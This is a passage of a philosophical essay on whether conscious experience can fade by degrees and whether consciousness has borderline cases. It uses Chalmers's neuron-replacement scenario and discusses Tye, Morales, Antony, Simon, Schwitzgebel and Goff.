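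Lotze held that feelings of pleasure and pain, unlike sensations, have intensities. He used this to explain why people attribute intensities to sensations. A piercing colour or a heavy noise also produces a feeling of being shaken in the sense organ, and people mistake the strength of that feeling for the strength of the sensation. Textor adds that someone in a good mood may take more pleasure in a painting that looks exactly as it did the day before. So Lotze could say that Joe's experiences of the uniforms and the crowd noise can change only in content, but he could not say this of Joe's headache, which weakens from a throb to a twinge.

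The philosopher Michael Tye once used a tone fading into silence as an example of borderline consciousness. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) reports that Tye rejects the example in his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* because people can hear silence. Tye has long tied the character of an experience to what it represents, and on his view the listener is definitely having an experience throughout, though for a while its content may be no more definite than "maybe a very quiet tone, maybe just silence". According to Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, he supports this with evidence that silences produce the same illusions of duration as sounds, which suggests that people perceive silence rather than merely infer it. Similarly, he holds that a patient whose pain is fading under morphine may pass through states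 that are hard to classify, but she goes on feeling something.

Tye confirmed in a comment beneath the post that, for him, the borderline cases concern what a person experiences. Another commenter, Shane Wagoner, doubted that even the content is indeterminate in the case of the tone. He argued that a listener who cannot tell whether there is still a sound is unsure because of what her experience is like. On either account, she is having an experience the whole time.

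In the examples of the tone and the paper, the world changes while the perceiver's senses keep working, so the perceiver hears the silence and sees the black. In Joe's case, the crowd is as loud as ever and the lights are on, but the surgeon is changing what produces his experience. A person in dreamless sleep beside a ticking clock hears neither the ticking nor silence. If silicon cannot support experience, Joe must end up like the sleeper, not like someone listening to silence. Tye has a good reason to deny that the end of a tone is a model for the end of experience, but this doesn't show that experience could never weaken in some other way when the brain itself is failing to produce it.

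### Intensity as a quantity of its own

Morales (2023), in *Mental strength*, revives David Hume's idea that our perceptions differ in "force and liveliness", and proposes that all sensory experiences share a single magnitude of felt intensity. For example, someone late for work stubs her toe on the way to the shower and can think of nothing else. A few seconds later the pain is still sharp, unpleasant and in the toe, but it is weaker, and she remembers that she is late. Morales calls this intensity the pain's mental strength. He thinks that vivid mental images and striking sights have it too, because experiences of different kinds crowd one another out. Intense pain can keep a person from seeing what is in front of her, and a daydreamer can lose track of her surroundings.

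The crowding out is weak evidence for a shared magnitude, since limited attention could also produce it. Morales replies that attention changes intensity only within limits. A person who gives her full attention to a mild pain does not normally find it excruciating, and one who tries to ignore an excruciating pain does not normally make it disappear. This shows that attention is different from intensity, but not that pains and colours share the same kind of intensity.

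Morales argues that intensity is not just part of an experience's content, using the example of distraction from pain. Suppose a person has damage of size 5 on some scale in her toe, and her pain drops to 3 when she thinks about something else. If intensity were just part of the content, she would now be representing the damage inaccurately. But if distraction merely made her less accurate, she would sometimes represent the damage as 7 and feel more pain, which does not happen. Morales finds it far-fetched that distraction would always bias people towards underestimating damage.

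The bias may be less strange than Morales suggests. He reports in a note that attention typically makes things look brighter and larger, not dimmer or smaller. He thinks these effects are also changes in mental strength, but size is surely part of what an experience presents, and it is hard to see how a more intense experience of a circle could be an experience of a bigger circle. If attention can shift apparent size in one direction, it could also shift apparent damage in one direction.

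Soland, in *Pain Intensities*, raises a different problem for explaining pain by what it represents. We also feel heat through harmless touch. If the intensity of a pain were only the represented strength of the stimulus, warmth should shade smoothly into pain as the temperature passes about 108°F, where heat begins to hurt. If the onset of pain instead seems like the start of something new, then the intensity of a burn is more than a continuation of the intensity of warmth.

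Morales also uses examples from mental imagery, which are closer to Joe's colours. At least some people can vividly imagine the dim light of a candle, so the vividness of an image is not simply the brightness of the thing pictured. It does not depend on sharp outlines either, since some people can strongly picture a childhood home that they remember only as a blur. Morales lists six influences on the strength of an image: sensory qualities (such as brightness), clarity, the number of details, how much the details stand out, stability, and the feeling that the object is present. Someone who shared Lotze's view would point out that most of these concern what the image presents. The image of the dim candle, for example, could be vivid because it is detailed and steady.

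If there is such a magnitude, Joe's red could fade to nothing, whereas the colour procedures would leave white or black at the end. Morales describes mental strength as rising from zero when an experience begins. It could presumably fall to zero again, and a red experienced with no strength at all is not experienced. If a hundred billion neurons contributed equally to the strength of Joe's red, replacing the last of them would remove one hundred-billionth of the original strength, which is as small a final step as Chalmers could want. The fraction is only an illustration, because Morales compares mental strength to temperature rather than length, and doubts that it means anything to call one toothache twice as strong as another, though we can say which is stronger.

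Joe would be an odd case of low mental strength, however. Morales uses mental strength to explain why a severe headache gives a person more reason to take an aspirin than a mild one does, and why people introspect strong experiences more accurately than weak ones. Joe's headache leads him to take an aspirin just as the spectator's does, and he describes it with the same confidence. If the headache has weakened, its strength no longer has the usual effects. If all his experiences weakened together, they might still compete for his attention as before, since the headache could remain stronger than the noise, and the noise stronger than the red. But a mild pain would still have the effects of a severe one.

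### Being less conscious

Mental strength is a property of particular experiences, and someone could accept it without agreeing that Joe himself is less conscious than the spectator. In a 2016 paper that Schwitzgebel lists among works that reject borderline consciousness, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen doubt that a single scale of "levels" could rank conditions such as sleep, anaesthesia and epileptic absence. They propose describing these conditions along several dimensions instead. The same doubt applies to Joe's colours. A sighted person experiences many things that a blind person does not, but it would be strange to call her more conscious for that reason. Likewise, a patient who experiences one shade of red where the spectator experiences eight has less varied experience but need not be less conscious.

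The blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* goes further and denies that it makes sense to speak of degrees of phenomenal consciousness. A patient can be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but being partly awake is definitely like something. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz argue that it does make sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. Even if they are right, the answer could be no, and Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* leaves that possibility open.

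In *The Light & the Room*, Lee examines the common metaphor that a conscious creature has the lights on inside. He points out that "consciousness" could refer to the light, which is what makes a creature feel some way at all, or to the illuminated room, which is what it feels like to be that creature. In these terms, a patient who sees pink for red has a room of a different color. Those who say that his experience itself has diminished presumably mean that the light is dimmer. The metaphor makes the two changes easy to confuse, because dimming the light in a real room also changes how everything in it looks. Schwitzgebel remarks that a dim light is still determinately on.

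### A pale red and a weakly experienced bright red

Imagination offers a rough test of whether low intensity differs from a pale colour. Suppose that a woman looks at a pale pink shirt and, while she is looking, pictures a bright red one. Someone hands her a paint chart and asks her to match both. For the shirt in front of her she chooses the chip with 25 percent saturation, and for the one in her mind she chooses the chip with 100 percent. What she sees is paler than what she pictures, but for most people the seeing is much the more vivid experience. So a pale colour that someone experiences vividly is not the same as a bright colour that she experiences faintly. (People with aphantasia, who form no mental images, cannot try this.)

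It is harder to show that the imagined shirt differs from a seen one only in intensity. It probably has fewer creases, its outline wavers, and it does not seem to be in the room. If she steadied the outline and filled in the creases, would the imagined shirt still seem weaker in some way apart from its colour, clarity or detail? Morales would expect the feeling of presence, at least, to make a further difference. Lotze would expect her either to find no remaining weakness or to let the shirt turn pink without realizing it.

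Joe is also supposed to be seeing the uniforms, not picturing them. To imagine his condition, a reader has to imagine seeing bright red weakly, which is different from weakly imagining bright red. A faint mental image of a red shirt is still an image of a shirt that looks bright, and it does not depict weak seeing. The candle example does not help, because it too involves strong or weak imagining. Pain is a closer case, since the ache in the toe seems to weaken while remaining the same sort of ache in the same place. This is some reason to think that a headache could fade to a twinge without becoming a different sensation, but it does not settle whether an experience of colour could fade in the same way.

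### Shifted colours and lost distinctions

Chalmers has his own reason for thinking that a change of colour is not enough. He says that the Fading Qualia argument fails to rule out a silicon isomorph that sees blue where the spectator sees red. A patient halfway through the operation would see some colour in between. Although he might seem to describe it wrongly, he has a milder version of the same shift. When he claims that two things look different to him, they do, and when he claims to be having an intense experience, he may well be having one. What he calls "red" is not what the spectator calls "red", but anyone who thinks that colours could shift in this way has already accepted that.

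The shift preserves the pattern of likenesses and differences within his experience. On the colour wheel, red is at 0° and orange at 30°. Turning the whole wheel back by 60° changes red to magenta, and turning it back by 120° changes red to blue. Either way, the colour that replaces orange is still 30° from the colour that replaces red. (The wheel is only a rough map of experience, since equal angles do not always look like equal differences.) Fading, by contrast, shrinks the differences between colours. On a screen, the red and the orange differ only in their green light, which is at 0 percent for the red and 50 percent for the orange. When the saturation of both falls to 25 percent, the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 12.5, and at 0 percent both colours are white. If they darken instead, the gap is also 12.5 points at 25 percent brightness, and it disappears when both are black.

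A gap of 12.5 points can still preserve a distinction, which is a problem for using pink as an example. A patient whose colours had all faded to a quarter of their saturation might keep every distinction that the spectator has, in the same order but closer together. If he said that the uniforms looked bright red, he wouldn't obviously be wrong. If "bright red" is his name for the strongest red he experiences, what he says is true, just as a patient with shifted colours can truly call an experience "red" that the spectator would call "blue". Chalmers could answer that the faded patient remembers the colours he saw before the operation and wrongly believes that they have not changed. He would then be seriously wrong about how his present colours compare with his earlier ones, but not about everything he is experiencing.

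When shades merge, no reinterpretation of Joe's colour words will make his reports true, because he says that two shirts look different when they look the same to him. With two shades left, he is wrong about 12 of the 28 pairs of shirts. Very small shifts of colour would involve little error, which also explains why Chalmers is not troubled by them. Between a dark red and a slightly darker one there may be nine intermediate shades, with no two neighbours distinguishable. He concedes that his arguments do not exclude a shift of that size between isomorphs, which he considers arbitrary but too slight to be interesting.

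The Fading Qualia argument therefore doesn't require Joe to see pink. Chalmers needs Joe's experience to decline before it disappears, so that it doesn't end suddenly, but a change from red to pink is not by itself a decline. He also needs Joe to be wrong about so much that he is hard to believe in, and a loss of distinctions in Joe's experience serves that purpose better than any particular colour.

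Chalmers expects some distinctions to disappear before others because experience would otherwise end suddenly. This reasoning holds only if intensity cannot fall while the distinctions remain. If it can, Joe could experience all eight shades more and more weakly, with each still distinct from the others, until they vanished together at an intensity already close to zero. He would then be right about all 28 pairs of shirts, and his only mistake would be about how strongly he was experiencing them.

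## The view that consciousness is all or nothing

If Joe's experience weakened until it vanished, replacing one more neuron with a chip would at some point take him from very little experience to none. Many philosophers think there would have to be such a replacement however his experience declined, because at any moment a creature either has some experience or has none. Schwitzgebel counts Searle and Chalmers among them, though the two tell the replacement story differently. The view is compatible with every kind of fading except one in which there is no settled fact about whether Joe is experiencing anything.

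Schwitzgebel now rejects the view, but he once found it strongly intuitive. In the blog post *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), he described picturing a man slowly going bald, and a bottle that is neither clearly in a backpack nor clearly out of it because it has partly melted or is hanging half out. He could make sense of vagueness in both cases, but not of how it could be vague whether a creature had experience.

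We can try to imagine a borderline case of consciousness in a garden snail. Perhaps the snail has a meagre experience of the damp leaf beneath it, or perhaps it feels nothing. Someone who tries to picture a state in between, such as a feeling of dampness so slight that it hardly counts, has still pictured a feeling. Schwitzgebel puts the thought on his opponents' behalf: "A half-something is already a something." The same thing happens if we try to picture the moment of waking, since whatever we imagine turns out to be either an experience or a blank.

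In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares asking whether someone is conscious with asking whether a light is on. A dim light is still on, so Simon can accept that consciousness varies in intensity while denying that "she is conscious" could be true to a degree. He thinks "voluminous" works the same way, since objects have more or less volume, but even a tiny volume is still some volume. He also allows that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, because the person has a sensation either way.

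Someone who thinks consciousness has borderline cases can compare it to an electric stove ring, though the comparison illustrates the view better than it supports it. The ring gives off a little radiation even when cold, and as it heats up in a dark kitchen there may be no exact moment at which it begins to glow.

People's expectations of science may be better evidence. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, points out that we expect research to show whether octopuses are conscious, but not how many hairs a man needs to avoid being bald. Chin quotes Chalmers, who says that there either is or is not something it is like to be a mouse, and that we cannot define the mouse's experience into or out of existence. But people could reasonably expect research to settle most cases even if it does not settle all of them, just as biologists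 can tell whether almost anything is alive but still disagree about viruses.

### A demand that nothing could meet

Schwitzgebel replies that the snail exercise asks for something contradictory, an argument he first made in *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*. To imagine a state from the inside is to imagine what it is like to be in it, but by definition there is nothing it is determinately like to be in a borderline state. Anyone who imagines what the snail's condition is like has therefore imagined some other condition. Schwitzgebel compares this to refusing to believe in a shade that is only sort of green until someone matches it to a sample of definite green. It is also like looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald ones.

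If he is right, the exercise would fail whether or not borderline cases exist, so its failure is not evidence against them. The idea of a borderline case also contains no contradiction, unlike the idea of a four-sided triangle. Schwitzgebel imagines a schoolchild who complains that she cannot conceive of a number whose square is −1, because nobody can count 3*i* sheep. She is right that nobody can, but mathematicians and physicists still use such numbers.

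They can still use them because they know exactly how to calculate with them. Schwitzgebel admits that he has much less to offer, only clear cases on either side and reasons to expect something in the middle. He also concedes that an impossible demand can be fair. If something about consciousness required every borderline case to be imaginable from the inside, the impossibility of imagining one would be a good reason to deny that there are any. Michael Antony and Simon have each tried to show that vague concepts in general must meet a requirement that the concept of consciousness does not meet.

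### Antony's missing series

Antony, in papers from 2006 and 2008, begins with what it takes to understand a vague concept. On Schwitzgebel's reconstruction, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who is competent with a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases.
2. To conceive of the borderline cases, she must be able to conceive of a series in which some part or property changes little by little, until a clear non-case has become a clear case.
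3. There is no part or property that could change in this way and lead from a state that is clearly not conscious to one that clearly is.
4. So the concept of a conscious state is sharp, not vague.

A series of cases leading to baldness can be made from men with less and less hair. Antony argues that consciousness has nothing that corresponds to hair. Having qualia or a point of view already implies being conscious, so the first state in a series to have either would be conscious outright. A brain's physical structure or functional organization can change by tiny steps and does not imply consciousness, but these features matter to consciousness only according to particular theories. The concept itself is neutral among those theories, so materialists, dualists and idealists can all use it when they argue with one another.

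For example, Chalmers and those who think that experience needs living cells disagree about whether experience is lost somewhere along the surgeon's series of brains, but both sides understand the word "conscious". Its meaning doesn't imply that a half-silicon brain is a borderline case of consciousness in the way that a half-covered scalp is a borderline case of baldness.

Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but thinks the argument fails. Antony's conditions for conceiving of borderline cases, as worded, require only that clear cases, borderline cases and non-cases have some constraint in common, and the fact that they all exist would satisfy this. Antony seems to intend the stronger condition that variation along a single dimension explains why each case falls where it does. But the philosopher Berit Brogaard has argued that this would stop even "bald" from being vague, and baldness does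 seem to depend on the length and thickness of hairs as well as their number. Simon also doubts that the concept of consciousness is as neutral as Antony says. A person might think that functional complexity is part of the idea of a conscious being, without accepting any materialist theory. She could then build a series of beings of gradually decreasing complexity.

Schwitzgebel says that Antony makes the contradictory demand again. Antony considers the objection that we fail to conceive of borderline states only because we cannot introspect them. He replies that this would not show that the boundary is vague, and repeats that to imagine the boundary is to imagine what the states on either side are like. Schwitzgebel accepts the first point, since his own case for borderline consciousness rests on the gradual nature of its physical basis. But he argues that if we have to imagine the boundary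 by imagining what states are like, we will never find a borderline state.

This is a fair criticism of what Antony says about qualia and points of view, but not of what he says about physical and functional properties, which nobody has to imagine from the inside. On those, Schwitzgebel grants that full competence with a vague concept includes a good sense of its borderline cases, and that we have no such sense for consciousness, but he replies that we may not be fully competent with the concept. People in the year 1500 used the concepts of gold and of being alive successfully, though they knew little about what either involved. They might have expected gold to shade gradually into lead and thought that nothing could be half alive, though the reverse is closer to the truth.

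Tye resists the comparison of consciousness with life. When biologists gave up the idea of a vital force, they could say that it had never existed, but it would be absurd to say that experience had never existed. The comparison doesn't require anyone to deny experience, though. Animals and plants were still alive after biologists abandoned the vital force, and experiences could likewise still exist after we gave up a mistaken belief about their boundary.

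A stronger objection is that we know consciousness in a way that nobody in 1500 knew gold. Philip Goff, in a 2017 book that Schwitzgebel discusses, holds that someone who attends to an experience in the right way grasps its essence. If so, there may be no hidden facts about consciousness for science to uncover. Schwitzgebel replies that introspection is imperfect and doesn't reveal the physical basis of experience. He adds that someone can know a thing's essence without knowing how to classify borderline cases. Someone may know that gold is the element with 79 protons in each nucleus and still not know whether a nucleus in the middle of splitting counts as gold. The experiences that people attend to carefully are also likely to be clear cases of consciousness, so even excellent introspection might never reveal a borderline one.

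Antony himself draws a parallel with life, and suggests that our concept of consciousness could change from sharp to graded as we learn more. His argument is about the concept we have now, so it applies to Joe only if that concept is correct.

### Simon and cases that show why they are borderline

Simon asks for a description rather than a whole series. He holds that every borderline case has what he calls a positive characterization, a description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker why the case is borderline. If she learns that Al is 5'10", she can see why he is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall compared with ordinary European men. (His height would not show this if he were being compared with a room containing many professional basketball players.) Similarly, an annual income of about $200,000 can show why someone is borderline rich, and a certain reddish shade can show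 why something is borderline orange. Calling Al a borderline case of tallness would not count, because that says he is borderline without showing why.

Simon sets this requirement because he thinks ordinary speakers can detect vagueness. He contrasts vagueness with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, about whether anything in our use of "plus" settles what the word means. If nothing does, it may be indeterminate what 67 plus 58 is. But it would be odd to call "plus" vague, since no amount of competence in arithmetic would make anyone sensitive to the indeterminacy.

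The next part of the argument involves zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. Unlike Robot, who has chips for neurons, a zombie matches the person particle for particle. Simon does not need zombies to be possible. He needs them only to be conceivable, in the sense that nobody could rule them out just by reasoning from the physical facts. He then argues:

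1. Suppose that some physical description is a positive characterization of a borderline case of consciousness.
2. Then someone who knew that a creature fitted the description, and who had completely mastered the word "conscious", could work out that the creature was a borderline case.
3. From this she could conclude that at least one thing is not determinately a zombie, since a borderline case of consciousness does not determinately lack it.
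4. But if zombies are conceivable, physical information and mastery of language are not enough for that conclusion.
5. So no physical description is a positive characterization of a borderline case of consciousness.

The argument also covers functional descriptions, so it disqualifies most of the examples in the literature. These include brains whose neurons are gradually moved apart, signals almost strong enough for the brain to broadcast widely, and creatures such as fish and slugs that meet some of our usual criteria for consciousness. A description of Joe as half neurons and half chips would fail for the same reason.

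Descriptions that mention experience might do better. Simon can't rule them all out on principle, but he finds fault with the ones that philosophers have suggested. Suppose that consciousness is brain activity at about 40 hertz. Then a borderline case of that activity is a borderline case of consciousness. But nobody could learn that consciousness is 40-hertz activity by mastering the word "consciousness", so the description still doesn't show a speaker why the case is borderline. Or suppose that a creature feels either pain or nothing, and it is vague which. Then we need a positive description of its borderline pain, which is just as hard to provide. Finally, someone might describe a person drifting off to sleep, in the state that Italians call *dormiveglia*. This description makes vagueness seem likely, but it is equally consistent with experience stopping at an exact moment that nobody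 can identify.

Schwitzgebel thinks a good theory could gradually make the idea of borderline consciousness familiar. Some scientists hold that information in the brain is conscious when enough of the brain's systems share it through a "global workspace". Suppose they are right, and that a workspace of a certain size is definitely large enough for consciousness but one 1,000 units smaller definitely is not. Researchers could then study workspaces that fell short by 360 or 742 units and find out which animals had them. Simon could answer, as with the 40-hertz example, that a person can master the word "conscious" without learning this theory. But it is hard to see why that should matter if the theory is true. The researchers would know of particular borderline cases and could explain what made them borderline, though a person could not follow the explanation just by knowing the language well.

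Much therefore depends on whether every borderline case must have a positive characterization. Simon's main examples are words such as "tall", "rich" and "orange", whose borderline cases we can see or measure. He regards the verdict on consciousness as a new prediction of his thesis, but a critic might just as well regard consciousness as a counterexample. The gap between physical and experiential descriptions also affects clear cases. By Simon's reasoning, no physical description of a woman watching a basketball game would let us work out that she is conscious, yet he does not infer that she isn't. We recognize clear cases of consciousness because each of us has been one, but nobody can learn to recognize a borderline case that way if there is nothing determinate to notice while being one.

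Geoffrey Hall's 2023 article *Is Consciousness Vague?* criticizes Antony and Simon on different grounds, based on the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. Hall explores how vagueness in consciousness could spread upwards and prevent anyone from definitely knowing of a borderline case. For example, if Thomas Nagel was right to suggest in 1974 that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves in a state that resembles it, then a good enough imitation of a borderline conscious state may also be only borderline conscious. It would then be vague whether the person had managed to imagine anything, and we might be surrounded by borderline cases without definitely having imagined one. Height doesn't raise this problem, because a tape measure works equally well on people who are tall, short or in between.

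Simon concedes that positive characterizations might exist in a vocabulary that nobody has yet developed. He takes seriously Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does, and that matter also has an inner nature, which explains consciousness. If this view were true and we had words for that inner nature, we might be able to describe borderline cases after all. Simon also leaves open that "conscious" might be indeterminate without being vague, as "plus" would be if Kripke's puzzle had no solution. In that case, there might be no fact about whether Joe is conscious.

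### Whether some experiences are closer to the border

Antony and Simon could avoid the paradox by asking only about clear cases. Two men may both definitely have plenty of hair, though one is nearer to being bald. The question is whether two states can likewise both definitely be experiences, though one is nearer to not being an experience. A commenter named Ryan raised this difficulty beneath Schwitzgebel's 2021 post. Answering it doesn't require anyone to imagine a borderline state, so Schwitzgebel can't dismiss it as contradictory, and he takes it up in his later article.

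One of Schwitzgebel's answers is that some vague words, unlike "bald", have clear cases that all seem equally far from the border. A car, a bus and a bicycle all seem to be outright vehicles, yet "vehicle" has borderline cases, such as a motor home without its wheels or a piece of cardboard that a child is using as a sled. Experiences might likewise all be equally far from the border. This answers Ryan's question, but it is less help against Simon, because we can describe the cardboard sled and see at once why it is a doubtful vehicle. For consciousness, Schwitzgebel has to rely on his explanation of why borderline cases are so hard to find.

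Schwitzgebel's other answer is that some experiences may be nearer the border because they are less vivid, harder to introspect, or less available to the rest of the mind. Ryan had suggested similar measures, such as how many experienced qualities a state has and how much of the person's field of experience it takes up, but he doubted that any would make one definite experience less conscious than another. Schwitzgebel prefers not to rest his case on such measures.

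He is probably wise not to. If vividness is the measure, and it is something a person feels, like the mental strength that Morales describes, then an experience with very little of it would be close to having none. But any felt vividness would still be felt, so the border would be sharp. Simon can accept that. A pinhead is nearer than a football to having no volume, but it definitely has some. Availability to the rest of the mind is a more promising measure, since a state could be slightly available without being available enough for consciousness, and "enough" is vague. But whether availability has anything to do with consciousness is a matter for theory, and Antony would object that the concept of consciousness does not settle the question.

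Asking whether some clear cases are closer to the border than others is therefore a poor test of whether the border is sharp. The example of vehicles suggests that a vague word need not have clear cases at different distances from the border, and the example of volume shows that a sharp property can have them. Even if no experience seemed closer to the border than any other, we could not conclude that the border was sharp.

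### What the view costs

In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then familiar versions of three rival theories are false. The first identifies conscious states with complex physical states of the brain, the second identifies them with complex functional states, and the third is a dualism that takes experience to be something over and above such states but correlated with them. Suppose that a person is conscious exactly when a certain number of her neurons are firing together. It can be vague whether a cell has begun to fire, and whether two cells are firing close enough in time to count as "together". If being conscious has no borderline cases, it cannot be the same thing as a condition that has them, or correlate perfectly with it. Simon notes that the leading theories could then be at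 most approximately right.

Materialists can avoid this result by saying that the concept is sharp but mistaken, much as people in 1500 may have been mistaken about life. If they insist that it is both sharp and correct, they face a further problem, which Simon acknowledges. Something would have to make "conscious" the name of just one of countless exact physical properties that differ by as little as a molecule or a millisecond. They cannot reply that speakers never settled which one, as a supervaluationist can about the exact number of grains in a heap, because they think that "conscious" is not vague.

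Goff (2014) argues in *Orthodox property dualism* that a dualist must treat consciousness as sharp if she believes that laws of nature connect physical properties with experience and that vagueness is a feature of language, not of the world. According to Schwitzgebel, the argument relies on the dualist's belief that we grasp the nature of consciousness directly. If the word "conscious" could be made precise in several ways, she should be able to discover those ways by thought alone. Schwitzgebel doubts this, for the same reason he thinks a person could know the essence of gold and still not know whether a splitting nucleus counts as gold.

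A dualist who accepts that consciousness is sharp has three options. She could say that nothing is conscious, but she believes in consciousness. She could say, with common sense, that some large objects are conscious and others are not. But then the laws must draw an exact line between them, and a slight change to one fundamental particle could make the difference between an object that has experience and one that has none. Goff finds this deeply implausible. So the dualist has to say that all large objects are conscious, including chairs. On that view, Joe, Robot and the seats in the arena all have some experience, though presumably not the same kind.

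Common sense may have a better defence than Goff allows. In the photoelectric effect, light frees electrons only above a threshold frequency, and their spare energy rises smoothly from zero as the frequency increases past that threshold. A law of nature could introduce experience in the same way. A single particle might then determine whether an object had any experience, but the experience would be so slight that the exactness of the line would hardly matter. Chalmers's objection to experience ending suddenly would not apply either, since it concerns the loss of a rich experience.

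Tye treats consciousness as partly sharp and partly vague. He used to think it was simply vague. In his 2021 book, he argues that consciousness must be vague if it depends on physical states, but that it cannot be vague because nobody can conceive of a borderline case. He resolves the conflict by distinguishing two elements. A conscious state has to represent something in a way that is ready to guide thought and action, and it can be vague whether a state does this. It also has to have a property that Tye calls consciousness*, which has no content and no borderline cases. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* reports that he thinks this property belongs to matter at its most basic level, so that quarks are conscious* but not conscious. On his view, a suitable representing state gets the property from the particles that make it up.

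Schwitzgebel objects that there is no evidence in physics of consciousness*, and that Tye still hasn't explained how to conceive of a borderline case. Tye can say that borderline creatures would fall somewhere between honeybees, which he argues are conscious, and box jellyfish, which he argues are not, but anyone can say that without mentioning consciousness*. It is also unclear whether consciousness* passes to a creature's states when they are neither definitely ready to guide thought and action nor definitely not. If it passes to them at some exact point, that point looks as arbitrary as the sharp lines that Tye finds unacceptable in other theories. If it is vague whether it passes to them, then it is still vague whether the creature has any experience, even though consciousness* itself is sharp.

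In a comment on the post, P. D. Magnus raised another objection, which resembles the surgeon's operation. Suppose that some particles lack consciousness*, and that a box of them from deep space spills on Magnus, replacing some of the electrons in his body. Losing one or two conscious* electrons would surely not make him unconscious, but what about losing a thousand, or 10²³, or all of them? Schwitzgebel could think of replies, such as that one conscious* particle is enough or that the two kinds of particle repel each other, but he found them inelegant or ad hoc.

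Joe's surgeon does not make this kind of exchange. On Tye's view, the particles in a silicon chip are conscious*, just as those in a neuron are. If the chips also take over representing the game, Tye has no obvious reason to think that Joe's experience fades.

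## The view that consciousness has borderline cases

Schwitzgebel's replies to Antony and Simon leave room for borderline cases of consciousness but give no reason to believe in them. For that, he argues by elimination. People disagree about whether garden snails, honeybees and jellyfish are conscious. Schwitzgebel leaves that question open and points out that any complete answer must take one of four forms: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline cases. A sharp line might separate two species of toad, one with barely enough of whatever consciousness requires and the other with slightly too little. An earlier version of the argument, in the blog post *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), listed the view that only humans are conscious as a separate option. He now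 treats that view as another sharp line, which our ancestors may have crossed between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*.

The surgeon's operation poses the same choice in miniature. If the spectator is conscious and Robot is not, the series between them contains either one replacement that ends experience or a stretch of borderline cases. (If Robot is conscious, as Chalmers concludes, there may be no transition to explain.)

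Schwitzgebel thinks something radically contrary to common sense must be true about consciousness, so he does not dismiss the first two options for being strange. He argues instead that most people who accept either of them must still choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

Even if everything is conscious, down to single electrons, it is unclear whether every pair of electrons, or every scattered collection of particles, is also conscious. Three particles form seven collections, counting each particle alone, and ten particles form 1,023. Schwitzgebel estimates that if every collection in the observable universe were conscious, each particle in a person's body would belong to perhaps 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Most panpsychists would rather say that a person is conscious and that the collection made up of her left shoe and a moon of Jupiter is not. They then have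 to say whether the line between conscious and nonconscious collections is sharp.

Someone who thinks that nothing is conscious usually objects to a theoretical idea, such as that experiences are immaterial or that people cannot be wrong about their own experiences. She presumably still wants a word for the psychological property that people at a basketball game have and stones lack. Schwitzgebel calls this property quasi-consciousness and asks whether it has a sharp boundary. Someone who denies consciousness can agree that quasi-consciousness has borderline cases, as attention does, and still deny that anything has experience in the disputed sense.

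### Properties that depend on how much

A man with a full head of hair is definitely not bald, but baldness depends on how much hair a man has, which comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel therefore calls baldness a categorical property with a graded basis. He argues that consciousness is probably also such a property, because nearly every naturalistic theory makes it depend on having enough of something.

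Global workspace theory holds that information is conscious when enough of the brain's systems share it, which leaves room for borderline cases. Suppose there are ten such systems, including those for memory, speech and planning. A sound is conscious if information about it reaches all ten for a full second, and unconscious if the information reaches none. It is much less clear how to classify the sound if the information reaches six systems for a fifth of a second, or all ten for a fiftieth. Animals raise the same difficulty. Jellyfish and snails have far less centralized nervous systems than humans, but they too coordinate whole-body movements with neural signals, and the theory gives no exact point at which such coordination becomes a workspace.

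On other theories, an animal is conscious only if it can learn flexibly, remember one event long enough to connect it with another, or represent its own mental states. Animals have these abilities to different degrees, as do members of one species at different ages. Even having a brain is a matter of degree, if we count the simplest clusters of nerve cells.

A graded basis does not guarantee borderline cases. Weight comes in degrees, but "heavier than a kilogram" has an exact boundary, because people chose an exact number. Schwitzgebel argues that nothing in the theories of consciousness picks out an exact number of systems or milliseconds. Anyone who claims there is a sharp line has to explain where it comes from. The line might mark a large and sudden change in the brain or the arrival of the first tiny amount of experience.

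### Freezing water

Consciousness might begin suddenly, as water turns to ice after cooling without much change. Workspace theorists have reason to expect this because the neurons that make up the workspace excite one another, so a strong enough signal grows until it has spread everywhere, while a slightly weaker one dies away. Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, describe how Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed the theory through computer models and many brain-imaging studies.

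Schwitzgebel first objects that such changes are fast but not instantaneous. Water takes time to freeze, and a beam takes time to snap. So unless consciousness depends on a jump at the quantum level, even a sudden change in the brain leaves the mismatch Antony described between a perfectly sharp property and a process with in-between stages.

His main objection is a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, and it can suddenly support a coin. If experience began as suddenly, we should expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change suddenly with it. Much does change when a sleeper wakes, but if she was dreaming, her experience had already begun. The start of dreaming does not match a single change in the sleeping brain either, since people report dreams both from REM sleep, known for long, story-like dreams, and from other stages. Animals' abilities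 form a rough continuum, and no one has found a moment in the development of a fetus or infant when everything changes at once.

The alternative is that experience begins suddenly while nothing else changes much. Consciousness would then no longer correspond closely to the brain processes that supposedly explain it, or to any of the evidence that researchers use to detect it. Consciousness would also make almost no difference to what anyone thinks or does.

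A defender of the leap can answer part of this. A heater may come on at an exact moment and warm a room slowly, and experience could likewise begin suddenly but take time to affect memory and action. The slow changes in a person waking up would then be compatible with a sudden and important cause. But some sudden change in the brain should still correspond to the start of experience. The reply also doesn't help with animals, because two species of toad that have existed for a million years have had time for any difference in experience to show in their behaviour.

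### A pennyworth of experience

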